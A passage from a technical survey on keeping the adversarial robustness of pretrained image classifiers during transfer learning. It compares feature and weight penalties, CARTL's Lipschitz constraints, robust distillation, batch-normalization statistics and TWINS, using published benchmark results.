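| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 77.73 | 17.55 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 | 25 |
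| Frozen backbone | 72.05 | 17.70 | 25 |

At λ = 0.005, clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with the robust backbone frozen, and robust accuracy was almost the same. A frozen ordinary CIFAR-100 backbone gave 83.05% clean accuracy and no robustness, so the penalty closed about two thirds of the gap in clean accuracy between the two frozen backbones. A slightly smaller share of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly under attack (last column). Reducing λ by another factor of five removed most of the robustness, so the useful range is narrow.

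The best value also depends on the task. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred between two halves of CIFAR-100, λ = 0.005 lowered robust accuracy to 10.52%, compared with 15.86% for the frozen backbone. They needed λ = 0.01 to keep robust accuracy at 15.68%, and this raised clean accuracy from 58.48% to 63.32%. At λ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 55.14%, worse than with frozen features, perhaps because the frozen runs used augmentation and the penalised ones did not.

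Shafahi and colleagues also used the penalty to fine-tune a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean images from the same dataset. With λ = 0.00005, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71% with little or no loss of robustness. Accuracy rose from 22.76% to 23.44% under PGD-20 but fell from 23.16% to 22.94% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

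### What a feature penalty leaves free

The penalty compares the two networks only on clean images, whereas robustness depends on how far a perturbation δ moves the features. The triangle inequality splits that shift into three parts:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \le \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x+\delta)\| + \|g_0(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\| + \|g_0(x)-g(x)\|$$

The last term is the distance being penalized, so training keeps it small. The middle term is the original backbone's feature shift, which fine-tuning cannot change. The first term compares the original and fine-tuned backbones on the perturbed image, and nothing in the loss limits it. If it is large while the other two are small, the fine-tuned backbone's feature shift must also be large.

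A one-dimensional example shows how much the networks can differ. Suppose the original feature is g₀(x) = x, the training images lie at whole numbers, and fine-tuning produces g(x) = x + 5 sin(2πx). The sine is zero at every whole number, so the penalty is zero. But perturbing a training image by 0.25 moves the original feature by 0.25 and the new one by 5.25.

A real network has much less freedom, since the same weights must work for tens of thousands of images and start from robust values. An experiment in *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) suggests that the starting values matter a great deal. It used ordinary ImageNet backbones and an attacker who builds perturbations from the public backbone without access to the fine-tuned network. Networks trained with a penalty on feature changes in all layers were very vulnerable to this attack if they started from the backbone's weights.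 Those that started from random weights were much less vulnerable and had nearly the same clean accuracy. So two networks can match the same features on clean images and still respond quite differently to perturbed ones. Chin and colleagues explain that the penalty makes the networks' features match only at the training images, which are scarce in transfer learning.

For a robust backbone, this suggests that much of the robustness preserved under the penalty comes from starting at robust weights and staying close to them. If so, longer training or a higher learning rate would preserve less robustness at the same λ.

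A penalty on the weights limits that movement directly. The standard version, L2-SP, adds

$$\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

where θ₀ is the backbone's original weights. Because it doesn't depend on any images, it restricts the network's behaviour on perturbed inputs as well as clean ones. Its weakness is that it treats all weights alike, although some layers are far more sensitive than others, as the RiFT measurements showed. A uniform penalty strong enough to protect the most sensitive layers would also hold back layers that could change safely.

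Chin and colleagues compared both penalties with plain fine-tuning, again on ordinary backbones. On a dataset of photographs of human actions, the attack fooled the plain fine-tuned network on 73.75% of the images it had classified correctly. The figure was 92.16% with the weight penalty and 93.51% with the feature penalty, but 5.82% for a network trained from scratch. On CUB-200, the weight penalty made no difference, while the feature penalty raised the attack's success rate from 50.33% to 58.83%. The penalties therefore tend to preserve the backbone's response to attacks, including its weaknesses. This supports using them with a robust backbone, although Chin and colleagues did not measure how much of its robustness they would preserve.

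### Tests in which the penalty did worse

Chen and colleagues repeated the λ sweep for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet 34-10 and a PGD-100 attack. At λ = 0.005 they obtained 84.86% clean and 8.59% robust accuracy, about half the robustness that Shafahi and colleagues had reported. At λ = 0.01 they obtained 81.45% and 16.67%, close to the 81.90% and 15.42% of the original sweep at λ = 0.0025. The two studies found nearly the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but at different values of λ. The training schedules may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues generally trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate starting at 0.1, while Shafahi and colleagues trained for about 50 epochs at a rate they give as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another.

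Partial fine-tuning, which retrains only the last blocks and has no penalty, reached 86.92% clean and 25.38% robust accuracy on the same transfer with six blocks retrained. No λ in either sweep came near that result.

Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on four other transfers. The last column of the table shows their method, CARTL, which adds two constraints to partial fine-tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255.

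| Transfer | LwF penalty (%) | Partial fine-tuning (%) | CARTL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 85.90 / 6.67 | 92.83 / 17.64 | 93.96 / 22.21 |
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB | 70.34 / 15.85 | 80.40 / 30.25 | 83.07 / 47.34 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 94.32 / 4.68 | 94.86 / 11.52 | 94.76 / 21.65 |
| GTSRB to SVHN | 81.80 / 1.08 | 93.91 / 6.08 | 94.07 / 15.26 |

The penalty gave lower clean and robust accuracy than partial fine-tuning in every row. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Chen and colleagues did not tune λ for each task but kept it at 0.1, the value that had preserved the most robustness on CIFAR-10. A smaller λ would probably have raised clean accuracy, but it is less likely to have raised robust accuracy much, since robustness stayed level or fell as λ decreased in both CIFAR-10 sweeps. In the transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the two methods had almost equal clean accuracy,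 but partial fine-tuning had more than twice the robust accuracy.

The distance between tasks explains more of the result. Features that separate animals and vehicles may separate house numbers or traffic signs poorly, and the penalty discourages replacing them. The clean accuracy of 70.34% on GTSRB, ten points below partial fine-tuning, fits this explanation. But robustness was lower even relative to clean accuracy. Of the GTSRB images classified correctly without an attack, about 23% were still classified correctly under attack with the penalty, compared with 38% after partial fine-tuning.

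The remaining difference probably comes from what each method preserves. Partial fine-tuning leaves the early layers unchanged, so they process clean and perturbed images as before, and lets the late features adapt. LwF lets the weights of every layer change but keeps the last hidden layer's features similar on clean images, even though these features are the most specialised for the old task. For a distant task, this restricts useful changes while permitting harmful ones. The LwF penalty also gave the lowest clean and robust accuracy when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on only 50%, 20% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

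### Penalties and replay during adversarial fine-tuning

In adversarial fine-tuning, the trainer already has attacked images and can include them in the penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, tested this before proposing their own method, which uses batch-normalization statistics. They fine-tuned a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 on attacked images x̃ with the loss

$$L_{CE}(f(\tilde{x}),y)+\lambda\,\|g(\tilde{x})-g_0(\tilde{x})\|_2$$

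This version limits the first term of the triangle inequality, which the clean penalty does not constrain. The paper also tests replay, which mixes images from the pretraining dataset, ImageNet, into fine-tuning. An optimal-transport method selects these images. The network keeps a second head for the old classes, and the loss includes that head's error on attacked versions of the images.

Neither addition raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning without either addition gave clean and robust accuracy at least as high. On Caltech-256, both additions raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy.

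Poor tuning is a weaker explanation here, because Liu and colleagues searched five values of λ for the feature penalty, from 0.00001 to 0.1, along with the learning rate and weight decay, and kept the model with the best robust accuracy. They suggest that the penalties may still have been too strong and hindered learning on the new task. The search results only partly support this, since the best models used λ = 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on Caltech-256, although weaker settings were available for both. Some of the differences may also be noise, as repeated runs of plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 varied by more than a point in robust accuracy.

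The penalty's target may be a bigger problem. The backbone had trained against perturbations of 4/255, but the attacks in fine-tuning went up to 8/255. When an attack exceeds 4/255, g₀(x̃) may be far from the features of the clean image, and the penalty then pulls the new network towards damaged features. The penalty also had less to add than in clean fine-tuning, because adversarial training on the new task supplies most of the final robustness when all weights are free to change. The result therefore does not contradict the gains Shafahi and colleagues found without adversarial training.

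### Feature distance minimization

CARTL prepares the backbone for transfer instead of trying to hold it in place afterwards. Chen and colleagues decide in advance which blocks the new user will freeze. During adversarial pretraining, they then add a penalty on the distance between the outputs of the last frozen block for the clean image x and the attacked image x̃:

$$L_{AT}+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|h(x)-h(\tilde{x})\|_2$$

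Here L_AT is the adversarial training loss, h(x) is the output of the last frozen block, and d is the number of values in that output. This method is called feature distance minimization. Ordinary adversarial training only has to keep the final predictions stable, so intermediate features can shift as long as later layers correct for it. Transfer replaces or retrains those later layers, so the correction may be lost. The extra term trains the frozen layers to produce features that are already stable.

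Whoever trains the backbone has to choose the number of frozen blocks before pretraining, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Users who download a finished robust backbone cannot add the term without repeating adversarial training.

### Lipschitz constants and non-expansive fine-tuning

The retrained layers can amplify even a small shift in the frozen part's output, just as a deep head can. The largest factor by which a layer can enlarge the distance between two inputs is its Lipschitz constant, and the constants Λ₁ to Λ_k of successive layers multiply:

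$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le \Lambda_k\cdots\Lambda_2\Lambda_1\|x-x'\|_2$$

Suppose an attack shifts the frozen features by 0.5, and eight retrained layers follow. If each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.3, the product of the constants is about 8.2, and the shift can grow to about 4.1 at the output. If each constant is 0.9, the product is about 0.43, and the output shift is at most about 0.22. A function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is called non-expansive.

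For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm σ(W) of its weight matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value. Non-expansive fine-tuning divides each retrained layer's weights by this norm and multiplies them by a constant β between 0 and 1:

$$W_*=\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

Because computing the norm exactly at every step would be slow, Chen and colleagues estimate it with one round of power iteration, which multiplies a stored vector by the matrix and its transpose. They also replace the sum at the end of each residual block with an average, because adding two signals can double a shift that both contain. Training still uses only clean images.

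For convolutions, the constraint is looser than its name suggests. Chen and colleagues flatten each filter into a row of a matrix and compute the matrix's norm. But with a 3 × 3 filter, each input value enters up to nine overlapping patches, so the convolution can amplify a shift by up to three times that norm.

### The effect of each constraint

Chen and colleagues tested the constraints when transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with β = 0.4. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

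| Method | 4 blocks retrained (%) | 6 blocks retrained (%) | 8 blocks retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial fine-tuning | 83.22 / 25.23 | 86.92 / 25.38 | 90.82 / 18.54 |
| Non-expansive fine-tuning | 83.72 / 26.29 | 86.87 / 27.95 | 90.92 / 29.97 |
| Both constraints (CARTL) | 85.51 / 28.47 | 87.79 / 30.94 | 91.30 / 29.34 |

With eight retrained blocks, non-expansive fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 18.54% to 29.97% at about 91% clean accuracy. Feature distance minimization added two to three points of robustness with four or six retrained blocks, but none with eight. Chen and colleagues attribute the missing gain to the smaller frozen part, since this penalty is applied during pretraining and stabilises only the features that enter the retrained layers. Non-expansive fine-tuning, the more effective constraint, requires no special pretraining, so it can be used with public backbones.

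The value of β mattered most when many blocks were free to change. With both constraints and eight retrained blocks, robust accuracy was 17.62% at β = 1, 21.60% at β = 0.6 and 29.34% at β = 0.4, while clean accuracy stayed between 91.1% and 91.7%. Dividing by the spectral norm without further shrinking (β = 1) was no better than plain partial fine-tuning. The smallest β tested worked best, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

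The Lipschitz argument does not fully explain these gains, because batch normalization can cancel a rescaling of the weights. In training mode the layer normalizes with the current batch's statistics, so if the preceding weights change by a positive factor c, the numerator and denominator both change by c:

$$\frac{cWh-\mathrm{mean}(cWh)}{\mathrm{std}(cWh)}=\frac{Wh-\mathrm{mean}(Wh)}{\mathrm{std}(Wh)}$$

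Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the output is the same for every β. Liu and colleagues use this property in their analysis of TWINS and show that it disappears when the statistics are fixed. In CARTL, Chen and colleagues froze the affine parameters of all batch-normalization layers, so the learned scale could not grow to compensate for a small β. But they kept updating the running statistics in the retrained layers, because training hardly converged when those statistics were frozen. These layers therefore still divided by the batch's standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues do not discuss whether this cancels their constraint.

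Batch normalization cannot cancel the whole effect of β. In a standard Wide-ResNet, the second convolution of each block joins the shortcut, which carries the block's input past the convolutions, before the next batch-normalization layer. A smaller β gives the shortcut more weight, so the retrained blocks change the incoming features less. The final linear layer has no batch normalization after it. With β = 0.4, the difference between two classes' weight vectors can have a length of at most √2 × 0.4, or about 0.57. A logit gap of 3 then requires the features to lie at least 5.3 from the decision boundary. Freezing the affine parameters helps because a learned scale could enlarge the features and make that distance easy to reach. These two effects may explain the improvement, but separating them would require an experiment that applies β only to the final layer.

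Chen and colleagues also measured robust accuracy with only one attack, PGD-100 with a step size of 2/255, and did not run AutoAttack or the Carlini–Wagner attack. A hundred steps make it unlikely that the attack stopped too early, but gradient masking could still have inflated the results. Some of the 11-point gain from non-expansive fine-tuning would probably survive a stronger attack because the gain is so large, but the two- to three-point gain from feature distance minimization is less certain.

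A later method applies a similar penalty during training and fine-tuning, to help networks resist new kinds of attack rather than learn new classes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* penalises the largest distance an attack can create between the logits of a clean image and its perturbed version. Across a sequence of attacks that included spatial distortions and colour changes, the penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack by 5.48 percentage points. Random noise could replace the attack when computing the penalty in initial training, and required less computation, but fine-tuning still needed perturbations from an attack. This supports the view that a penalty has to cover the damaging directions to preserve robustness.

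### Distilling intermediate features

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The LwF penalty is a special case in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher. A student that doesn't start as a copy can have a different architecture, but it doesn't inherit robustness from the teacher's weights.

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, transfer robustness this way without generating any attacks. Their method blends pairs of training images and their labels in random proportions, a technique called mixup, and passes each blend through both networks. At the end of every block, it records the maximum activation of each channel. This gives one vector a_T for the teacher and one vector a_S for the student, and the loss compares their directions:

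$$\left\|\frac{a_T}{\|a_T\|_2}-\frac{a_S}{\|a_S\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

The method adds this term, taken over all blocks, to the classification loss. If teacher and student have the same classes, it also matches their predicted probabilities. The choice of channels follows earlier work showing that attacks activate channels that clean images rarely use, and that adversarial training makes the two activation patterns more alike. Awais and colleagues also bound the student's robust error by terms that include its distance from the teacher on perturbed images. They then replace the perturbed images with mixup blends, but they prove this step only for two-class problems under further assumptions.

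With a teacher adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the student reached 90.76% clean accuracy on the same dataset and 53.93% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training of the same architecture with TRADES gave 84.92% and 53.08%. A student that matched only the teacher's predicted probabilities on clean images had 0.21% accuracy under PGD-100 and 0% under AutoAttack, so matching the intermediate features was essential for robustness.

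Matching the teacher's features in all blocks gave 56.65% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.37% for the middle block alone and 33.13% for the last block alone. The LwF penalty covers only the last hidden layer, so matching earlier features as well might improve it. This is a guess, because the students in these experiments did not start from robust weights and learned the same classes as their teacher.

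Awais and colleagues also tested transfer from an ImageNet teacher to a CIFAR-100 student. The student reached 65.69% clean accuracy and 24.14% under PGD-20, compared with 60.40% and 23.50% for adversarial training on CIFAR-100. They do not report AutoAttack results for this transfer. In another of their experiments, with a smaller student and a CIFAR-100 teacher, MixACM's lead over adversarial training shrank from 3.30 points under PGD-20 (28.24% to 24.94%) to 0.08 points under AutoAttack (22.02% to 21.94%). The ImageNet transfer's 0.64-point lead under PGD-20 could therefore disappear under AutoAttack, although its advantage in clean accuracy would remain.

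The student also needs enough capacity. When the student had 0.04% of the teacher's parameters, MixACM gave 3.75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training of the same small network gave 38.85%.

### Distillation on perturbed images

Much of the distillation work of 2025 and 2026 puts attacks back into training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets the usual feature distance on clean images beside a worst-case version:

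$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Here g₀ is the teacher. Its features come from the clean image and the student's from the perturbed one, so the target stays fixed during the attack, unlike in the test by Liu and colleagues. This closes the gap in the clean penalty. If the student's features for every perturbed version of an image are within a distance r of g₀(x), so are its features for the clean image, and no perturbation can move them by more than 2r.

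Computing the maximum exactly is impractical. An attack on the student may underestimate it, while interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible range of every activation, gives a guaranteed upper bound. De Palma combines the two to train networks with certified robustness, meaning a verification program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding distillation to an existing certified training method raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, AutoAttack accuracy from 69.03% to 70.62%, and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved. Ordinary teachers gave worse results than robust ones.

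In the 2/255 experiments, the simpler distance on clean images did about as well as the combined version. This is not evidence that the clean penalty would preserve robustness during clean fine-tuning, because the certified training loss was already controlling the student's behaviour on perturbed images. The teacher and student also learned the same dataset, so the experiments did not test the worst-case penalty on a new task.

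A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. In adversarial distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities while an attack perturbs the student's input. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with various teachers. A teacher with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%. Students did better when the attacks that fooled them also fooled the teacher, so Lee and Chung's method gives more weight to images where this happens. They also argue that methods which match features or gradients on clean images inherently sacrifice some robustness to avoid computing attacks.

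*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), a later analysis by the same pair, traces the failures to images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. All 60 ResNet-18 models failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, compared with 1,559 for a much larger Wide-ResNet. If the teacher is confident about such images, the student can match it only by memorising noise, which makes the student less robust on test images. An uncertain teacher avoids this, so Lee and Chung recommend choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on these images instead of by its own robust accuracy.

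A backbone that serves as its own teacher has the same capacity as the student, which removes one cause of this mismatch but not all of the risk. In their experiments with a teacher and student of the same architecture, a teacher checkpoint from late in training, when it had begun to overfit, made the student overfit more, while an earlier checkpoint reduced overfitting. The choice of checkpoint may therefore matter for feature penalties too, though these experiments matched probabilities, not features.

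Other work from 2026 tries to recover clean accuracy by adding a second teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) combines a robust teacher with one that specialises in clean images. The student matches intermediate features from both teachers in one version and from only the robust teacher in another. Both versions had higher clean accuracy than the single-teacher method they extend, with similar robust accuracy. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy of 52.46% on CIFAR-10 and 28.49% on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-18, about half a point above the strongest competing method on each. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 1.32 points lower than that competing method's.

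## Batch-normalization statistics

The running means and variances in a backbone's batch-normalization layers can still change when its weights are frozen. The resulting loss of robustness can be small or severe, depending on how much the new images differ from the pretraining images.

### The batch-normalization formula

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to make deep networks train faster. It treats each channel separately. If a is one value in a channel, the layer computes

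$$\mathrm{BN}(a)=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}}+b$$

Here μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and shift b are the affine parameters. The network learns them by gradient descent, like its other weights, and can use them to undo the normalization where that helps.

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch, over all images and all positions in the channel, so the output for one image depends on the others. For the running averages, a typical rule moves the stored mean a tenth of the way towards the batch mean μ_B at each step, and treats the variance in the same way:

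$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,\mu_B$$

At test time, everything in the formula except a is constant, so the layer multiplies a by γ/√(σ²+κ) and adds a fixed number. This multiplier determines how much of a perturbation passes through the layer, and it depends on the stored variance σ² as well as the learned scale γ.

### How a frozen backbone changes

Suppose that one channel of a robust backbone has a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, with γ = 1 and b = 0. A clean image produces the value 3 in this channel, and an attack raises it to 3.5. The user freezes all the weights and trains a new head on images for which the channel's mean is 2.5 and its variance 0.25. Ignoring κ, the layer's outputs at test time are:

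| Stored statistics | Clean image | Attacked image | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pretraining (mean 2, variance 4) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After updating (mean 2.5, variance 0.25) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Replacing a standard deviation of 2 with one of 0.5 makes the same attack shift the layer's output four times as far, even though no weights change. Multiplying γ by four would have the same effect on the perturbation.

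The change is also fast. With the rule above, ten batches raise the shift from 0.25 to 0.40, and after 44 batches the old averages contribute less than 1% to the stored values. One epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of up to 128 images.

Updating the statistics amplifies a channel most when it varies much less on the new images than it did in pretraining. Such a channel may carry little information about the new classes, but the update still brings it to the same scale as the others, which also amplifies whatever the attack adds to it.

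In PyTorch, users can easily miss that turning off gradients for a batch-normalization layer freezes its affine parameters but not its running statistics. To freeze the statistics too, they have to put the layer in evaluation mode, and do so again whenever the training code switches the whole network back to training mode.

### Statistics of clean and attacked images

Clean fine-tuning computes batch-normalization statistics on unattacked images from a new dataset, whereas a robust backbone's original statistics usually come from attacked images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, showed how much the attack matters by training a ResNet-152 on clean and attacked ImageNet images in separate batches. Each kind of image had its own batch-normalization layers, but both used the same weights in the rest of the network.

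With the layers for clean images, the network reached 79.3% clean accuracy, versus 78.9% for a network trained only on clean images. With the layers for attacked images, it reached 38.3% robust accuracy, versus 39.2% for a network trained only on attacked images. The attack used 2,000 steps, a budget of 16/255 and a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. When clean and attacked images shared one set of layers, robust accuracy was only 20.9%. The choice of normalization layers thus largely determined whether the same filters gave a robust classifier or an ordinary one. However, each set probably had its own affine parameters too, so the statistics may not account for the whole difference.

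Xie and Yuille also found that attacked images produce larger running means and variances than clean ones. Updating a robust backbone on clean images should therefore tend to lower the stored variances, which amplifies perturbations, as in the example above.

Liu and colleagues ran the corresponding transfer experiment with a robust ImageNet ResNet-50. They froze its weights, trained a new head, and let the running statistics update. After clean training on CIFAR-10, the network had 92.11% clean accuracy but 0.67% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. Clean and PGD-10 accuracy were 77.92% and 1.00% on CIFAR-100, and 81.41% and 21.01% on Caltech-256, whose photographs look more like ImageNet's. Training the head on adversarial images instead raised PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.46% but lowered clean accuracy to 79.48%.

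These results are hard to interpret without a control run in which the statistics are also frozen. Shafahi and colleagues' frozen robust ResNet-50 kept 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but against a smaller perturbation budget, 5/255. The difference in budget would explain part of the gap between 22.66% and 0.67%, and the updated statistics probably explain much of the rest.

### Freezing each kind of parameter

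The experiment with the proper controls is in the CARTL paper. Chen and colleagues ran it with partial fine-tuning on clean images, without CARTL's other constraints. They varied two choices independently:

- whether the running statistics in the frozen early blocks keep updating or stay at their pretraining values;
- whether the affine parameters in the retrained blocks keep training or stay frozen.

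Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255.

| Transfer (blocks retrained) | Neither frozen (%) | Affine parameters frozen (%) | Statistics frozen (%) | Both frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (8) | 91.17 / 14.36 | 90.70 / 17.41 | 90.86 / 14.89 | 90.84 / 18.54 |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB (6) | 93.02 / 30.22 | 92.13 / 32.22 | 89.29 / 32.22 | 88.94 / 34.53 |
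| CIFAR-10 to SVHN (6) | 95.29 / 3.88 | 95.16 / 4.90 | 95.24 / 9.22 | 94.86 / 11.52 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN (5) | 93.47 / 4.71 | 93.41 / 5.64 | 92.92 / 12.45 | 92.10 / 14.16 |

Freezing both gave the highest robust accuracy in every row. The largest gain was on SVHN with five retrained blocks, where robust accuracy tripled from 4.71% to 14.16% and clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 92.10%. In every row, the gain from freezing both was slightly larger than the sum of the gains from freezing each alone.

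The benefit of freezing the statistics depends on how much the new images differ from the original ones. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain the same kind of photograph, so updating the statistics hardly changes them, and freezing them added about one point or less. The house numbers in SVHN look quite different, and freezing the statistics there added five to nine points. The gain was greater with five retrained blocks than with six, perhaps because more layers kept their old statistics. Freezing the affine parameters had a steadier effect, adding one to four points on every transfer.

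Freezing both lowered clean accuracy most on the traffic signs of GTSRB, by about four points, and almost all of that loss came from freezing the statistics. The network misclassified 11% of clean images instead of 7%, a large increase in errors for a four-point gain in robustness. On the other transfers, freezing both lowered clean accuracy by less than one and a half points.

Chen and colleagues used the settings in the last column for their partial fine-tuning baseline, which did much better than the learning-without-forgetting penalty. A user who retrains the last blocks but leaves the normalization layers at their default settings should expect less robustness than that baseline had.

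Freezing the statistics in the retrained blocks as well made it hard for training to converge, so Chen and colleagues left this variant out of the comparison. The weights in those blocks change at every step, which changes the scale of the activations. Batch statistics correct for this immediately, whereas fixed statistics let the activations drift. The high initial learning rate of 0.1 probably made this worse, because according to Ioffe and Szegedy, normalizing with batch statistics is what makes high learning rates safe.

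Fixed statistics can work late in training, when the weights change slowly. Xie and Yuille switched to the running statistics towards the end of adversarial training on ImageNet, so that the layers behaved as they would at test time. This raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. A user could try the same in fine-tuning, though Xie and Yuille's experiment involved neither transfer nor clean images.

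The right batch-normalization statistics cannot make an ordinary network robust. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adapted only the batch-normalization layers of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network to attacked images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255 on 1,000 test images.

| What was adapted | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
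|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Running statistics | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| Affine parameters | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Both | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| All weights (full adversarial training) | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Adapting only the statistics did not improve robustness, and adapting only the affine parameters ruined clean accuracy. Adapting both gave about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, although the affine parameters are only 0.15% of the network's parameters. This fits the formula, in which the two act together through the multiplier γ/√(σ²+κ). Walter and colleagues found that these multipliers were lower on average after adaptation, and suggest that the network was switching off channels that an attack can easily exploit. For a robust backbone, the same reasoning suggests freezing both the statistics and the affine parameters, since changing either alters the multiplier.

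### How TWINS uses both sets of statistics

Freezing the statistics preserves robustness but makes it harder to adapt to the new images, as the result on GTSRB shows. TWINS, short for Two-WIng NormaliSation, tries to get the benefits of old and new statistics at once. Liu and colleagues designed it for adversarial fine-tuning with all weights free to change. Each training step works as follows:

1. Keep two versions of the network, which share all weights outside the batch-normalization layers. The frozen network always normalizes with the pretraining statistics. The adaptive network uses the current batch's statistics and updates its running averages.
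2. Attack every image in the batch with PGD, using the gradients of the adaptive network.
3. Pass half of the attacked images through the adaptive network and the other half through the frozen one.
4. Add the two losses and update the shared weights.

With f_a for the adaptive network, f_f for the frozen network and B for the number of images in the batch, the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B/2} L\big(f_a(\tilde{x}_j),y_j\big)+\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B} L\big(f_f(\tilde{x}_i),y_i\big)$$

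After training, the user keeps only the adaptive network. TWINS splits the batch between the networks, so each image passes through only one of them when the loss is computed. It therefore takes about as much time and memory as ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

The frozen network influences the result through the shared weights, which have to classify attacked images correctly under both the old and new normalization. This discourages the weights from taking values that work only with the new statistics. It resembles a penalty on changes to the backbone, but it applies only to changes that cause errors on the new task. Liu and colleagues consider it gentler than the feature penalty and the replay of ImageNet images, neither of which improved robustness in their tests.

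### The gradient argument

Liu and colleagues give a second explanation for the method's results, which concerns the size of the gradients. It starts from the property that complicated CARTL's weight constraint: batch statistics cancel any rescaling of the preceding weights. For a weight vector w and a positive constant c, therefore, L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

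$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

The gradient is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the weights, so halving the weights doubles it. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes the gradients larger over time only because the weights are smaller. The gradients' random variation between batches grows by the same factor.

Fixed statistics do not cancel a rescaling of the weights w. The gradient for one image is proportional to h/σ, where h is the input to the weights and σ is the stored standard deviation. It no longer contains the factor 1/‖w‖, so shrinking the weights does not automatically enlarge it. Adding the frozen network's loss therefore breaks the link between weight norm and gradient norm, and larger gradients have to come from directions in which the loss actually falls faster.

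The measurements partly support this. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, gradients were substantially larger with TWINS than with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Their relative variation (standard deviation divided by mean) was about the same on CIFAR-10 and lower on the other two. The weights also moved away from their starting point faster, which Liu and colleagues see as escaping a poor starting point for the new task. But they acknowledge that rescaling the weights should in theory leave the relative variation unchanged, because it changes the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. The argument therefore explains the larger gradients better than the lower relative variation.

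Moving quickly away from robust weights is safe only because the loss in adversarial fine-tuning, computed on attacked images, penalizes any drop in robustness. The loss in clean fine-tuning has no such penalty, so a larger step away from the backbone could be harmful. Liu and colleagues did not test TWINS with clean images.

### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 adversarially pretrained at 4/255 and fine-tuned it for 60 epochs with PGD-10 attacks at 8/255. Their main results come from the more robust of two runs, and they also report averages over three runs. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

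| New task | Adversarial fine-tuning, clean / robust (%) | TWINS, clean / robust (%) | Adversarial fine-tuning, robust, three-run average (%) | TWINS, robust, three-run average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 / 48.46 | 91.24 / 49.81 | 47.56 | 48.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 / 23.47 | 70.72 / 26.73 | 24.93 | 26.06 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90 / 43.85 | 76.86 / 43.69 | 43.39 | 42.43 |
| CUB-200 | 65.74 / 22.82 | 68.09 / 22.33 | 23.25 | 21.89 |
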